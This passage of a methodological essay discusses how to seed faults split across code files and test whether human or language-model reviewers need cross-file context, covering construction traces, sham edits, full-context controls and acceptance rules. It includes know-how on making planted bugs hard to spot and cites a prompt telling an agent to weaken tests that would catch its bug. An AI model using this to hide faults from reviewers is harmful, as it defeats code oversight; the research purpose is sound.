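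Trivedi and colleagues ran into both problems with MuSiQue. They screened each question with two models that had not trained on it, and kept only 26.5% of the second questions in their chains. When they later screened the finished validation set with newly trained models, 79.0% would have passed, so the filter had clearly worked. The new models had different training data, so not all of the remaining fifth had passed the first screening by luck.

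They also worried that the questions might be hard only for transformers, the type of neural network that had done the screening, so they tested an older type. It scored 13.6, while the transformers scored between 42 and 50. This rules out a shortcut that only the older network could use, but the check is weak because the older network was worse at reading to begin with. A stronger check would use a reviewer that was about as capable as the transformers but had no part in the screening.

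*JMedEthicBench* (2026) describes a more direct test. Its researchers kept harmful medical questions that at least two of five families of language models had refused to answer, then evaluated models from the same families. To check for bias, they compared these models with three from other families. They also subtracted each model's average score and each question's average score, so that a generally cautious model or an easy question would not distort the comparison. Experimenters who seed faults can use this method to check whether the screening model misses more of the kept faults than its general ability would predict.

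The safest arrangement is to split the reviewers into two groups before anyone sees a fault. The first group screens the candidates, and the experimenter then finalizes the set. The second group, made up of different people or models, reviews the kept pieces one at a time, and the experimenter publishes its hit rate as the single-piece result. The experimenter should also publish how many candidates the screening removed, because a set containing a quarter of the original faults supports a narrower claim than one containing nearly all of them.

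Discarding individual faults also keeps both the faults reviewers miss because the other piece is absent and those too obscure to notice even with all the code on the screen. The experimenter can instead screen the recipe used to seed the faults. This means seeding a trial batch, looking for whatever gave faults away, changing the recipe to remove it, and then seeding a new batch without discarding anything. No fault is in the new batch because a reviewer happened to miss it, so the hit rate on single pieces describes everything the recipe produces.

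## Whether seeding leaves a trace in a single piece

A reviewer can sometimes pick out the faulty file without understanding the fault, because the planted line looks different from the code around it. Such a line is a construction trace, a mark that reveals the edit rather than the fault. Suppose every other file in the token project gets the time from the helper `utc_now()`, but the agent that seeded the fault wrote `int(time.time() * 1000)` in `issue.py`. Milliseconds are harmless in that file, but a careful reader may guess that somebody worked on the function separately, look harder at it, and start to wonder about units.

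The leaky version of `verify.py` could easily arise if an agent switches `issue.py` to milliseconds, renames the parameter in `verify.py` to `expires_at_ms` to match, and leaves the comparison alone. The new name is a local cue for a human reader. Even a program that can't interpret time units could sort the projects perfectly, because the name occurs in every faulty project and in no clean one.

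Traces help reviewers who see only one piece, so they make splitting look less harmful than it is.

### Where traces come from

| Trace | What it might look like in the token project |
|---|---|
| Naming | a parameter called `expires_at_ms` when no other name includes a unit |
| Comments | a comment that justifies the expiry calculation, in a file with no other comments |
| Style | a needless helper function that wraps one multiplication |
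| Missing tests | tests for the signature and the user ID, but none for the expiry |
| Length | a 40-line `issue_token` among functions of five lines |
| Diff | a changed line that turns seconds into milliseconds |

Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021), in *ROMEO*, turned Juliet, a large suite of small C and C++ programs with deliberate flaws, into a dataset for training flaw detectors. They found that some function names gave away the answer by ending in "good" or "bad". In some kinds of test case, the presence of related functions alongside the one being examined also revealed whether it was flawed. To remove these clues, the researchers replaced Juliet's own function names with random ones and deleted the telltale functions.

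Some seeding instructions are meant to prevent traces, and others can cause them. The prompt in *BugPilot* (2025) forbids comments that indicate where the bug is, presumably because an agent might otherwise write them. The prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) tells the agent to delete or weaken tests that would catch its bug, and a reviewer who receives the test file may notice the gap. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) controls difficulty by requiring a certain number of changed files and lines, which can make an agent write more code than the fault needs.

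Even a one-word edit can be noticeable. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed faulty versions of the same hardware designs. They missed 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator, but 28 of 504 bugs a language model had introduced while writing the code. This is plausibly because the code around a swapped operator looks right for a different purpose, while the model's bug is part of code generated to look right as a whole.

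### Sorting functions by their words

Risse and colleagues showed how well a program can perform using traces alone. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on how often each word appears in a function. The classifier had no information about word order, so it could not determine what the code does. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

The table compares its F1 scores with the best published ones. The last column is the F1 score from flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

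| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

On Devign, the word-count classifier and the best detector both score close to what flagging every function would score, so accuracy is more informative. Accuracy is 63% for the word-count classifier, 68% for the best detector, and 52% for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul, the classifier did about as well as flagging every function.

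In the labelling study, only 39 of the 100 "vulnerable" functions from BigVul were actual sources of a vulnerability. A detector that flagged exactly those sources would miss 61% of the labelled functions and score about 0.56. The classifier scored 0.86, so it must have been predicting which functions the dataset's makers had labelled, including many they had labelled wrongly.

This doesn't prove that the published detectors use the same shortcut, and Risse and colleagues don't claim it does. They also caution that the low score on DiverseVul doesn't prove the dataset is free of shortcuts. Some of the words may be legitimate evidence, since functions that copy memory probably do have more memory bugs. That explanation is weaker for a seeded file and its clean twin, which do the same job in nearly the same words. If word counts distinguish the two files, the cause is almost certainly a trace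 or a local cue.

### Two injections that did not pass

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, planted faults in records of AI agents' runs, not in code, but their tests of these injections carry over. Each record lists the steps an agent took and links each step to the earlier steps it depended on. They accept an injection as evidence only if it passes five tests:

1. The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
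2. No baseline that looks only for marks of the construction can easily find it.
3. Faulty and clean runs look alike overall.
4. The labels do not depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real, in records whose links are known rather than inferred.

Their first attempt used 188 records of agents that had solved programming tasks. A simple rule had linked the steps by treating each step that touched a file as dependent on the most recent earlier step that touched the same file. In 82 records, they redirected a link to an older step, as if the agent had relied on an outdated version of the file. In the other 106, they deleted a link.

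Both edits break the rule, and no clean record does. A baseline that looked only for broken links identified the planted step in all 188 faulty records and flagged none of the 188 clean ones. The injection therefore failed the second test. A detector might succeed on these records by learning only the rule, so its success can't show that it has learned to recognize the fault itself.

The choice of location also leaked information about which steps had been altered. The injection worked by redirecting a link, so it never touched steps without one. Guessing at random among steps that had a link found the redirected ones 17% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing among all steps. A similar leak would occur if an experimenter seeded time-unit faults and compared the edited files with randomly chosen untouched files, most of which never mention time.

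For the second attempt, Zhao and colleagues used records of agents handling airline and retail requests. They replaced an identifier in one of the agent's actions with a similar one from another record, then recomputed the links from the values instead of breaking any by hand. Six crude baselines tested for traces such as an odd format or a typical position. Across 614 pairs, they found the planted step at rates between 1.9 points below chance and 3.4 points above it, within the 5-point margin that the researchers allowed. A scorer that used the definition of the fault found the step every time.

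They still recorded the second test as undetermined. A baseline that finds no trace is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there. To check this, they ran the baselines on positive controls, cases with a trace planted on purpose. Three of the six baselines reacted strongly. They had not shown that the other three could detect a trace, including the one that had scored 3.4 points above chance. They had also adjusted the injection while watching these same baselines, so the good scores came partly from tuning.

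| Test | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Documented kind of failure | passed | undetermined |
| No construction trace | failed | undetermined |
| Similar overall | undetermined | undetermined |
| Independent labels | passed | passed |
| Human confirmation, known links | not met | not met |

An early version of the evaluation software rejected the second injection, but the scorer given the answer had also failed, which exposed a bug in the software. An experimenter who tests for traces therefore needs a case where the right result is known in advance.

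### Asking judges to spot the planted bug

To test their seeded Java bugs, Qi and colleagues matched 700 of their bug-introducing code changes with 700 from the projects' real history, by repository and size, and asked two language models which change in each pair looked more realistic. The models chose the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time. The researchers required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, which is stricter than just failing to find a difference. As a positive control, they added needless helpers, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to 100 of the seeded changes, and the models' accuracy rose to 92% and 84.5%. The models could evidently recognise clumsy edits, but they might still have missed subtler traces.

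Human judges may have noticed slightly more. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, which the paper describes as only slightly above guessing. But they labelled 45% of the synthetic bugs as synthetic, compared with 35% of the real bugs. This 10-point gap is about twice its standard error if the answers are independent.

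*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. However, the supposedly natural bugs came from DebugBench, which the paper calls a synthetic benchmark, so the experts may have been comparing one set of planted bugs with another.

All three studies also compare planted bugs with other bugs, whereas an experiment on splitting needs to compare a file containing a planted bug with the clean version of the same file. A planted bug could look exactly like a natural one and still stand out from the clean version.

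The judges also had no chance to learn what the planted bugs had in common. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that training can make a large difference on questions about images and video. They gave a language model only the text of the questions. Before training, it scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and 24.2% on those in MMStar. They then trained it on four fifths of each benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until it had answered every question. Although the untrained scores were nearly equal, training raised the score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates, but by only 5.4 on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that require an image.

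### Training a classifier on the seeded files

An experimenter can do the same with code by training a word-count classifier to separate seeded files from their clean counterparts. Each seeded file and its counterpart should be in the same fifth of the data. Otherwise the classifier may train on a near copy of a test file, but with the opposite label, and can score below chance.

If many projects contain the leaky `verify.py`, the classifier will quickly find `expires_at_ms`, and a list of its most influential words will show the experimenter what to change. As with reviewers, a result at chance proves much less than a success. The classifier ignores word order, so it can't distinguish `now < expires_at` from `expires_at < now`, and a hundred faults may be too few for it to learn a rare pattern. The experimenter can measure its sensitivity by adding a known trace, such as an `_ms` suffix,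 to some of the seeded files and checking how common the trace must be before the classifier finds it.

It also helps to include a flaw that the classifier should be unable to detect. Brust and colleagues worked with compiled programs, which don't contain the programmer's comments, but one of Juliet's flaw types is a suspicious comment. Of the 31 test examples of this type, 25 were labelled safe, so a classifier with no other clue could score at most 80.6%, by calling them all safe. Theirs scored 77.4%, compared with 96.9% on the whole test set. The sample is small, but a much higher score would have meant that something other than the flaw was revealing the labels.

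In the token project, if the seeding edited only `issue.py`, then `verify.py` is identical in the faulty program and its twin, and nobody should be able to tell which program it came from. If a classifier can, the leak must be in the packaging, such as timestamps or file order. Zhao and colleagues found a leak of this kind in another part of their data, where the task was to spot tools that an agent did not need. In 340 of the tool lists, the one necessary tool came first. A rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 unnecessary tools with no errors.

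### Sham edits

A classifier can show that seeded files differ from untouched ones, but not whether the fault or the editing itself causes the difference. Sham edits, which change the same places by the same method without adding a fault, can separate the two effects.

For the leaky `verify.py`, the seeding renamed `expires_at` to `expires_at_ms`. A sham edit could rename it to `expires_at_s`, which is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers complain about time units in 5% of the untouched files, 12% of the sham-edited files and 40% of the seeded files. Editing the name accounts for about 7 points, and the other 28 come from the mismatch between `_ms` and `time.time()`. If reviewers had also complained about 40% of the sham-edited files, they would have been reacting to the suffix whether or not it was wrong.

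The comparison works only if the sham edits resemble the seeding edits. An agent hiding a bug may write differently from one tidying a function, so the two prompts should differ as little as possible. The experimenter should also check whether the classifier can tell seeded files from sham-edited ones. The sham versions need testing for faults too, since an agent can introduce one by accident.

Any later rewriting must also be applied to both the seeded piece and its clean twin. Qi and colleagues disguised their bugs with up to ten rewriting steps, and the average code change grew from 65 lines after one step to 244 after ten. A clean twin without those steps would be easy to recognise from its length alone.

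### Seeding both members of a pair

The experimenter can go further and put the faulty program and its twin through the same process, so that neither contains untouched code. For the token, an agent would write all four files of the crossed two-by-two design. Any mark the agent leaves in a file then appears equally often in faulty and clean programs, so no trace within a single file can reveal which programs are faulty, even a trace that nobody has thought to look for.

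Local cues such as `expires_at_ms` can remain. The method also requires a fault made of two halves, each of which is correct when paired with a different partner. A missing permission check usually has no such partner, so sham edits are a more practical control for such faults.

### Leaving out the diff

All this care is wasted if the reviewer sees how the file changed. Suppose the experimenter starts from the program that uses seconds and seeds the fault in `issue.py`:

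```diff
-    now = int(time.time())
-    return sign({"user": user_id, "expires_at": now + 3_600})
+    now = int(time.time() * 1000)
+    return sign({"user": user_id, "expires_at": now + 3_600_000})
```

The new lines look correct on their own, but the old lines show that the expiry used to be in seconds, so a reviewer will ask whether the code that reads it has changed too. The old version of `issue.py` supplies almost the same information as `verify.py`, so a reviewer who gets the diff has effectively received a second piece.

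Showing complete files without diffs, commit messages or version history rules out this source of hits, but it does not remove `expires_at_ms` from the file. It also limits the result to reviews of finished code, whereas much everyday review is of changes. To study those, the experimenter can add both `issue.py` and `verify.py` as new files in a single change, so the diff contains no old lines to compare.

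## Giving reviewers the full context

Suppose 60 people review `issue.py`, another 60 review `verify.py`, and none of them mentions units of time. This could mean that reviewers need both files to detect the fault. It could also mean that the fault is too obscure to notice even with both files open, or that `open_signed` converts the units and there is no fault.

When reviewers who see only single pieces miss a fault, their misses are evidence that it needs cross-boundary context only if similar reviewers find it when they have every piece it involves. This full-context control acts as a positive control, which CatchBench lacked for three of its baselines. Mixing self-contained faults into the single-piece review can't replace it, because finding those faults doesn't show that anyone could find the fault being tested.

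A test can show that the fault is real. In the token example, the test would log in, move the clock forward two hours and try to use the token again. The faulty program accepts the token, while both clean twins refuse it. Only reviewers can show how hard the fault is to notice, because that depends on them.

### Four conditions

"Full context" could mean the pieces involved in the fault or the entire repository, and these test different things. A complete experiment also needs a condition in which the reviewer reads just as much code but learns nothing relevant from it. The table shows these conditions for the token in a 200-file project. The last column gives invented figures for net detection, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

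| Condition | What the reviewer gets | Net detection |
|---|---|---|
| One piece | `verify.py` | 1 |
| One piece, padded | `verify.py` and image-resizing code as long as the other needed files | 2 |
| Needed pieces | `verify.py`, `issue.py` and the signing code | 70 |
| Whole repository | all 200 files | 40 |

Reviewers with the needed pieces read as much code as reviewers with the padded piece, but the image code used as padding contains no information about units. The 68-point difference between the two groups measures how much that information helps.

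Reviewers do 30 points worse when they are given the whole repository instead of only the pieces they need. The repository contains everything they need, so the drop comes from having to find the right files among 200 and having less time for each.

A team deciding whether to split its reviews will care most about the 39-point difference between reviewing one piece and reviewing the whole repository. That difference combines two effects, since reviewers who see the whole repository have more information but less focus. In a larger repository, the two effects could cancel out.

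Comparing the single piece with and without padding shows whether extra reading by itself changes the hit rate. For a context-dependent fault, the comparison can only reveal an increase, because the hit rate without padding is already about zero. To measure distraction, the experimenter has to pad a file that contains a self-contained fault, such as the version of `issue.py` that subtracts the hour instead of adding it.

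Length can change a detector's verdict. In *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026), four detectors compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious in only 12% to 28% of pairs. The share rose to between 59% and 91% when the researchers made the vulnerable version longer than the repaired one by adding comments, which did not change what the code did. When they added the same comments to both versions, the detectors still ranked the repaired version as more suspicious in most pairs.

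The experimenter should also keep the faulty program and its clean twin close in length and give both the same padding, so that length doesn't reveal which one is faulty. In the pairs studied in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), the repaired version is longer 87.5% of the time. A reviewer who always called the shorter version vulnerable would be right that often without reading any code.

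The padding should be real code from the same project, or reviewers will quickly learn to skip it. It also has to be irrelevant to the fault, which takes some checking. For example, if a padding file compares another stored time with `time.time()`, reviewers could infer that the project works in seconds, and `issue.py` would then look wrong.

Faults that involve more code may fail the full-context control simply because they are harder. Qi and colleagues asked coding agents to confirm seeded bugs by writing tests that exposed them. For one type of bug, they varied how much code it took to trigger it. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 80% of the shortest cases and 52% of the longest. The agent had to understand all of the extra code to write the test.

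### A benchmark where more context lowered the scores

For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review before accepting). The issues to find were those human reviewers raised at the time. Kumar sorted the pull requests into three types. In the direct type, the issue is visible in the changed lines. In the contextual type, a reviewer also needs unchanged code from the same file. In the cross-file type, the issue lies in files that depend on the changed ones.

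Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests in three settings. The first included the diff and a short summary of it, the second added extracts of surrounding code, and the third also added outlines of the tests. The table shows each model's overall score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Diff | Diff and file content | "Full" context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
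| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |

Every model scored lower with the richest context than with the diff alone. Kumar calls the decline monotonic, but the two Mistral models recovered slightly between the second and third settings.

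The extra code didn't help even where it should have been most useful. Kumar gives results by type for three of the models. On cross-file pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.17 with the diff to 0.14 with the richest context, DeepSeek V3 from 0.12 to 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini from 0.10 to 0.11. On contextual pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.22 to 0.09.

Kumar concludes that models lose track of the changed lines once other code surrounds them. That may be right, but the "full" setting held only about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred lines of code at most. That is only 500 tokens more than the first setting. Extracts from related files took up at most 300 tokens, and the diff covered at most four files, although the median pull request changed six. In many cases the model may never have received the file it needed, so no condition in the benchmark is equivalent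 to giving it either the needed pieces or the whole repository.

The types are also uncertain, because Kumar derived them from where human reviewers placed their comments. A reviewer who had read both token files might well comment on the changed line in `issue.py`, and the issue would then count as visible in the diff. Each type also applies to a whole pull request, so a cross-file pull request can contain issues visible in the changed lines. This might be why Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it saw only the diff, scored almost as well on cross-file pull requests (0.17) as on direct ones (0.18). The prompt also included the pull request's type.

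Finally, the score is not a detection rate. Kumar calculates it roughly as follows, where every term is between 0 and 1:

```text
score = 0.40 · share of human-raised issues found
      + 0.25 · precision
      + 0.15 · similarity to the matching human comments
      + 0.10 · usefulness for fixing the code
      + 0.05 · efficiency
      − 0.25 · share of comments that are fabricated
      − 0.15 · repetition
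      − 0.10 · excess of plausible but unmatched comments
```

If the share of fabricated comments rises from 20% to 40%, the score drops by 0.05 even if the model finds the same issues. That is nearly as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop between the first and second settings. Kumar's results table gives the share of issues found for the diff setting only, where it ranged from 21% to 31%, so it is unclear how much the extra context made the models miss issues and how much it made them fabricate more comments.

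*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, since it measured only hits. It tested four models on 509 vulnerabilities, showing them the vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. Three of 12 paired comparisons showed a significant difference. In one, adding the called functions cut GPT-4.1 Mini's hit rate from 74% to 54%.

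Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5% when given only the function. Without safe functions, the results can't show whether GPT-4.1 Mini became worse at recognising vulnerabilities or just less likely to flag any function.

The models also had little room to improve with context. One practitioner graded 986 explanations that the models had written from the function alone, and 928 correctly gave the vulnerability's type, location and cause. Lira and colleagues had selected functions that call other functions or have callers, which is true of most functions, and had not checked that detecting each vulnerability required seeing that other code. Some of the models may also have remembered the published vulnerabilities. When reviewers already find a fault from one piece of code, showing them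 more code can do little except lower the hit rate.

### Having the code and using it

Reviewers can fail the full-context control even with the decisive code in front of them. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* trained two small code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. It tested each model on three datasets, first with the function alone and then with its callers, the functions it calls and its global variables appended. Adding the context lowered accuracy in all six cases, by between 0.5 and 3.2 percentage points. The datasets were balanced between vulnerable and safe functions, so these figures take false alarms into account. But the function and its context had to share 1,024 tokens, which often left little room for the line that mattered.

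The researchers then had GPT-4.1 select and summarise the most relevant context, and the two models' accuracy still fell in all six cases. Accuracy rose only when they trained much larger models, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, to write out their reasoning. On the PrimeVul dataset, the larger one reached 67.8%. Without the reasoning training it scored 52.5%, barely better than guessing, while leaving out the selection step lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. If a reviewer fails even when given the context it needs, the experimenter may therefore have chosen the wrong reviewer.

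Agents that look up code for themselves differ even more. VulAgentRL, the model that Li and colleagues trained to query code outside a function, was compared with JitVul, an earlier agent that can also look up callers and called functions. Both had the same call graphs. Each judged vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and a pair counted as correct only if the agent was right about both. VulAgentRL got 37.8% of the pairs right, JitVul got 5.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which was given only the function, got 27.3%.

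Every condition has to use the same reviewers, or reviewers drawn from the same pool. If an experimenter had used Opus for the single pieces and JitVul for the full context, the added context would have appeared to make detection much worse.

VulAgentRL's training also shows that giving a model tools doesn't ensure that it will use them well. Before training, the model never called its tools and got 6.6% of the pairs right. After it learned from example investigations, it made 7.6 calls per function and got 26.4% right. Further training, which rewarded both correct verdicts and citing the right evidence, raised this to 37.8% with only 4.3 calls per function. Li and colleagues report no result for the trained model without its tools, so part of the improvement may come from learning what vulnerable functions look like.

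*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how often customer-service agents leave available evidence unread. In the study, a tool falsely reported that it had changed an airline reservation, which the agent could discover by looking up the reservation. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, it never looked up the reservation, and in another 27 it did so only after relying on the report. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs, although both had the same tools.

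Small changes in wording also mattered. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 of 115 to none. Coding agents seem to have a similar habit when writing code, since those in *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) rarely searched the repository for security-relevant code.

In the whole-repository condition, the experimenter should log which files each reviewer opens, because someone who reads `verify.py` but never opens `issue.py` has in effect done a single-piece review. Such reviewers should stay in the results, since those who do open the second file may have done so because they already suspected something. The needed-pieces condition avoids this problem by giving every reviewer all the relevant files, although they may not read them carefully.

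### Where context helped

The clearest gain comes from the retrieval step in the tool built by Guo and colleagues. The tool found 29 of 33 bugs with retrieval, but only 14 when the model saw just the file containing the bug. Removing retrieval also raised false reports slightly, from 6 to 8, so the tool did not find more bugs simply by reporting more code as faulty.

The losses were also where one would expect, among bugs that often depend on a value from another function. Without retrieval, the tool found none of the four bugs in which a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, down from three. It found one of the eight bugs in which an inadequate check allows division by zero, down from five. It still found four of the five memory leaks.

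However, retrieval both added code from other files and replaced a long file with a short selection of relevant code. The model may have found some of the 15 extra bugs more because the input was shorter than because it included code from other files. Guo and colleagues could have separated these effects by giving the model only the relevant lines from the original file.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search a real codebase for unknown vulnerabilities. They report that call-graph context and a better prompt together helped the three weaker models but didn't change the number GPT-5.5 found. They also tested the better prompt alone, and with project documents and configuration files instead of the call graph. The table shows the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

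| Model | Basic prompt | Better prompt | Better prompt and call graph | Better prompt and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Most of the gain came from the prompt. Once the models had the better prompt, adding the call graph helped only Gemma, and GLM found far fewer vulnerabilities with it than without it. The documents are the closest this literature has to a padded condition, and three of the four models did better with the call graph than with the documents. But Galea Curmi and Wilde didn't make the documents and the call graph the same length, and a configuration file can be relevant to a vulnerability. The number of vulnerabilities a model found could also vary by a third between runs.

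Each of the four models found one or two more of the 21 known vulnerabilities in other projects when given the call graph. Their combined total rose from 43 to 49 out of a possible 84. This is mildly encouraging, though the test included no repaired versions to reveal false alarms.

Context also helped a little in the Go code reviews by Sun and colleagues. Their best combination of nearby code and similar past changes raised the success rate by 3.76 points when the model listed every issue it could find, and by 1.16 points when it could name only the most important one. A full-context control that asks for a single finding could therefore miss much of the benefit. The context also has to include the right code. Zhang and colleagues blame the poor results of their retrieved excerpts on retrieving the wrong code.

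No published study appears to have run all four conditions on the same seeded faults. Most of the studies above used real bugs, often without establishing which ones needed context, and none compared the needed pieces with irrelevant code of the same length. They show that extra code can help or hurt, depending on the reviewer and the code's relevance. An experimenter can't use them to determine whether a particular seeded fault is suitable, so each experiment needs its own control.

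### A rule for accepting a fault

The experimenter should accept a fault if reviewers with the needed pieces do clearly better than all the single-piece reviewers put together. Both sides of the comparison have to be net of false alarms:

```text
advantage = net detection with the needed pieces
          − net detection from single pieces, combined
```

For the combined figure, one reviewer gets each piece, and the set counts as a hit if any of them names the fault. Before seeing any results, the experimenter might fix these two margins:

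1. The 95% interval for the advantage must lie entirely above 20 points.
2. The 95% interval for combined net detection from single pieces must lie entirely below 15 points.

The second margin excludes faults that leak badly but become even easier to detect with all the pieces. The numbers 20 and 15 are arbitrary, and an experimenter who expects splitting to have a small effect should choose stricter ones. Experimenters should choose the margins before the reviews, because afterwards it is easy to find one that admits a fault they want to keep.

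The table applies the rule to five invented faults. Each percentage comes from 60 reviews or, for the single pieces, 60 complete sets. The intervals treat the reviews as independent and are only approximate.

| Fault | Needed pieces: hits / false alarms | Single pieces combined: hits / false alarms | Advantage in points (95% interval) | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, original | 75% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 70 (55 to 85) | yes |
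| Token, leaky name | 80% / 5% | 60% / 5% | 20 (2 to 38) | no |
| Obscure rounding error | 10% / 5% | 5% / 5% | 5 (−7 to 17) | no |
| Missing input check | 90% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 10 (−9 to 29) | no |
| Mismatched currency | 50% / 10% | 15% / 10% | 35 (16 to 54) | not yet |

Almost no reviewers found the rounding error when they saw a single piece, so it would have passed a screen that used only single pieces. But almost none found it with all the pieces either, so it is no use for studying splitting.

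The hit rate is most misleading for the missing input check. The extra code prompted reviewers with all the pieces to complain about input checks whether or not one was missing, and they made the same complaint about 80% of the clean twins. Judged by hits alone, this fault looks as good as the original token, with a hit rate 70 points higher for the needed pieces together than for single pieces.

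The mismatched-currency fault is promising but uncertain. If the same rates held over 180 reviews, the interval for its advantage would narrow to between 24 and 46 points, and the fault would meet both margins. The experimenter can plan a second batch like this in advance, but adding reviews until a fault happens to pass would make a pass by luck too likely.

For a fault with two needed pieces, the rule takes 360 reviews. The faulty program gets 60 reviews with both pieces and 120 with only one, and the clean twins get the same number. This is affordable with language models. Lira and colleagues spent $7.23 on about 900 short reviews by the most expensive of their four models. It would be impractical with people, but they could test the seeding recipe instead, with each person reviewing different faults from a trial batch. The experimenter would then apply the margins to the batch as a whole.

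The padded condition can be a further check on a sample of the accepted faults. If reviewers do nearly as well with `verify.py` and the image code as with the needed pieces, the second file's content wasn't what helped them.

The experimenter should not use results from reviews of the whole repository to decide which faults to accept. The experiment is meant to measure, among other things, how often reviewers find a fault among 200 files, so choosing faults that they find easily there would make whole-program review look better than it is. As with screening on single pieces, the experimenter also needs new reviewers to measure how splitting affects detection of the faults that were kept.

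## Experiments with human inspectors

Around 2000, Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood at the University of Strathclyde studied how people detect faults that need cross-boundary context. They ran three experiments on inspection, in which people read code closely to find defects. They called a defect "delocalised" if recognising it takes information from outside the code under inspection. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes all three experiments.

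The word "delocalised" comes from work in the 1980s by Elliot Soloway and colleagues on how programmers understand code they have to change. They used "plan" for a set of related actions that together achieve a goal, and called a plan delocalised if its code is scattered through the program. In the token example, the plan to make tokens expire after an hour is split between `issue.py` and `verify.py`. A reader who sees one fragment at a time has to guess the rest from it, and Soloway and colleagues warned that such guesses are often wrong.

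### The library experiment

The participants were third-year students who had spent six weeks designing a library system and another six writing it in Java. They then had up to two hours to inspect about 200 new lines, which added videos and reservations. They also had a class diagram, a specification and Java reference material. Each of the two versions of the code had ten defects, some natural and some seeded. Of the 47 students in the course, 41 completed the experiment.

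Dunsmore marked nine of the 20 defects as needing information from outside the 200 lines.

| Defects | Share of students who found each one (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Delocalised (9) | 100, 91, 74, 50, 50, 48, 42, 0, 0 | 51% |
| Other (11) | 100, 94, 89, 87, 87, 83, 74, 74, 67, 48, 33 | 76% |

Six of the eight hardest defects were delocalised, but so were two of the easiest. Both easy ones conflicted with the class diagram and with what the students already knew about libraries. The diagram should count as part of the piece, so students may have had enough information to find these two defects without any other code.

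The two zeros appear to come from the same bug, which was in both versions. A loop deletes items from a list while stepping through it. When it deletes one item, the next moves into the gap and the loop skips it. The information missing from the method is how Java's `Vector` class behaves, but many experienced Java programmers know this by heart, so they could find the bug from that method alone.

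Half the students found a delocalised defect in this line, which should pick out expired reservations:

```java
if (today.after((Reservation) reservations.elementAt(i)))
```

The method `after` compares dates, but the code passes it a reservation instead of the reservation's date. Java allows this because `after` takes any object. To be sure of the defect, a student had to know about three classes in Java's standard library and one in the library system. Splitting the program would hide only the class in the library system.

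Two other defects involved several classes but needed nothing from outside the 200 lines. Students found them at rates of 89% and 87%. Two defects are a small sample, but they suggest that evidence scattered across classes isn't especially hard to use when the reader has all of it.

Dunsmore seems to have labelled the defects after seeing which ones students missed, to explain the pattern. Hindsight can bias such labels. The next two experiments are better tests because the researchers planned the mix of delocalised and local defects in advance.

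### Hotels and airlines

In the hotel experiment, 64 new students inspected extensions to a booking system, one for a gym and one for conference rooms. The analysis covers the 53 who completed the experiment. The researchers seeded ten defects in each extension, half of them delocalised, and the students also found three unseeded defects in the gym code.

Every student first inspected one extension without guidance. Two weeks later they inspected the other with a "systematic" technique, writing a short specification of each method and following its calls into other classes until they understood it. The average number of defects found rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for the gym and from 3.04 to 3.44 for the conference rooms, but both gains could easily be due to chance.

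Three of the delocalised defects went undetected when students had no guidance. With the technique, between 12% and 32% of students found each of them. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because every student used the technique second.

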